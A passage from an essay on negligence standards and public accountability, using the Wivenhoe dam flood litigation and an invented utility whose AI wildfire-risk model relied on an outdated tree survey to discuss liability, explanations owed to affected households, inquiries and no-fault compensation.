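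The appeal judges also applied a lower standard of care. Under Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority's act is wrongful only if it was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The judges set out a scale of four kinds of conduct to show the difference. The examples in this table are invented.

| Conduct | Example at a utility | Liable under the ordinary standard? | Liable as a public authority? |
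|---|---|---|---|
| The right choice, though harm was foreseeable | She leaves the power on after a crew has found the trees clear | No | No |
| An error of judgement that some people would have avoided | She reads a borderline forecast as mild | No | No |
| Something a reasonable person would not have done | The utility uses a two-year-old tree map in a fast-growing forest without checking it | Yes | No |
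| Something no authority could think reasonable | A manager hides a crew's report of a branch touching the line, and keeps the power on | Yes | Yes |

The appeal did not clear the engineers of every mistake. The judges agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecasts into account. One engineer had accepted in court that, on what he knew at 11:00 on 9 January, increasing the releases was the only reasonable decision, and the judges thought the strategy should have changed sooner. But he had waited for a meeting of all four engineers that afternoon, and the judges did not think waiting was so unreasonable that no dam operator could defend it.

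They also warned against hindsight. The city would have flooded to some extent even if Wivenhoe had released nothing, and for most of 9 January it was not clear that it would flood at all.

#### Judging professionals by their peers

Queensland law gives professionals a defence if a significant number of respected practitioners would widely accept what they did as competent. That defence failed at trial in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The judge reasoned that flood engineers everywhere work to a manual, so engineers who had departed from theirs were not following any practice in their field. The appeal court reversed the trial decision but did not revive the defence.

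To win on appeal under the lower standard, the claimants had to show that no other dam operator could have defended the decisions, and no witness had given evidence about that. The judges also counted it in Seqwater's favour that four experienced engineers had agreed on what to do. Their agreement seems weaker evidence than the judges allowed, because the four shared information and followed a strategy that the senior engineer had set, so their views were far from independent.

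Peer practice would be an even less reliable guide for geospatial AI, because little settled practice exists. If most utilities bought the same outdated map, using it would be common practice but no safer. A utility should expect a court to begin with its written procedure, as both courts began with the manual. The appeal judges treated the manual as "a practical document addressed to engineers, not lawyers", but it took years of litigation to settle what it required. The utility could spare its staff some of that uncertainty by marking which parts of its procedure are mandatory and which leave room for judgement.

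The lower standard also makes the outcome of a claim depend on who owns the line. In Queensland, families who lost their homes because of an old map could win against a private company but lose against a public authority that had made the same mistake.

The appeal judges called it artificial to divide one continuous operation into separate breaches according to who was on shift, since the engineers had worked together. They also doubted that Queensland law allowed a percentage split at all, because the relevant rule covers only wrongdoers who act independently. Dividing responsibility by shift would be just as artificial at the invented utility, where the threshold and the map were the same every evening, whoever was on duty.

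### What the public is owed

The Brisbane claimants waited ten years for a settlement, and much of the argument was about how to interpret a manual that few of them had seen. People harmed by an infrastructure decision should not need a lawsuit to get an explanation, but few have a statutory right to one. They are owed a reasoned account, a body that can question everyone involved, and some compensation before anyone has determined who was at fault.

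PG&E's report on its May 2026 shutoff is an existing example of a reasoned account. It gives the weather, the reasons for the shutoff and the damage that crews found afterwards. But the company wrote it for a regulator, and California requires such reports only after a shutoff, or after a utility has warned people of one and then left the power on. After the invented fire, an account to the 40 households could be short:

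> We left the power on because our model put the chance that your line would start a catastrophic fire that evening at 0.09 percent, and we cut the power when the chance is above 0.2 percent. The estimate was wrong because it relied on a tree survey that was two years old. With a current survey, we would have cut the power. We have stopped using the model's scores for any line with old data. The regulator will question us in public next month, and you can send it your own questions.

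Many lawyers would advise against sending this letter because a court might treat it as an admission. Queensland's Civil Liability Act removes part of that risk by preventing courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. The facts in the letter would come out in a lawsuit anyway if the utility had kept proper records.

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry is an example of a body entitled to ask questions. The state set it up within weeks of the flood, and it could summon witnesses and documents from any organisation. That power was missing in the public accountability gap described earlier. The commission questioned the dam engineers in public.

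Its history also shows the drawbacks of trying to learn lessons and assign blame together. The commission doubted the engineers' later written account of which strategy they had followed and when, and in 2012 it referred three of them to the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission, which cleared them. The judges could later reconstruct much of each shift from the event log, emails and a note of the meeting on 9 January. If the engineers had also recorded their strategy and reasons each time they set the gates, there would have been much less to dispute.

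Compensation can also come before a court decides who is liable. Queensland gave grants to flooded businesses, including some of the claimants, long before any ruling, and the trial judge later reduced those claimants' damages by the costs the grants had covered. The invented utility could likewise pay each of the 40 households $100,000 within a month. This would cost $4 million, the illustrative cost of a single shutoff, and a court could deduct the payments from any later award.

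Since 1974, New Zealand's accident compensation scheme has covered people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and in return they generally give up the right to sue for compensation. A similar scheme for fires would pay families sooner, but it would remove the lawsuits that expose old maps and refused budgets, so it would need an independent investigation of every serious fire. The regulator could set each company's contribution by its record, including the age of its maps, so that careless utilities pay more than careful ones.
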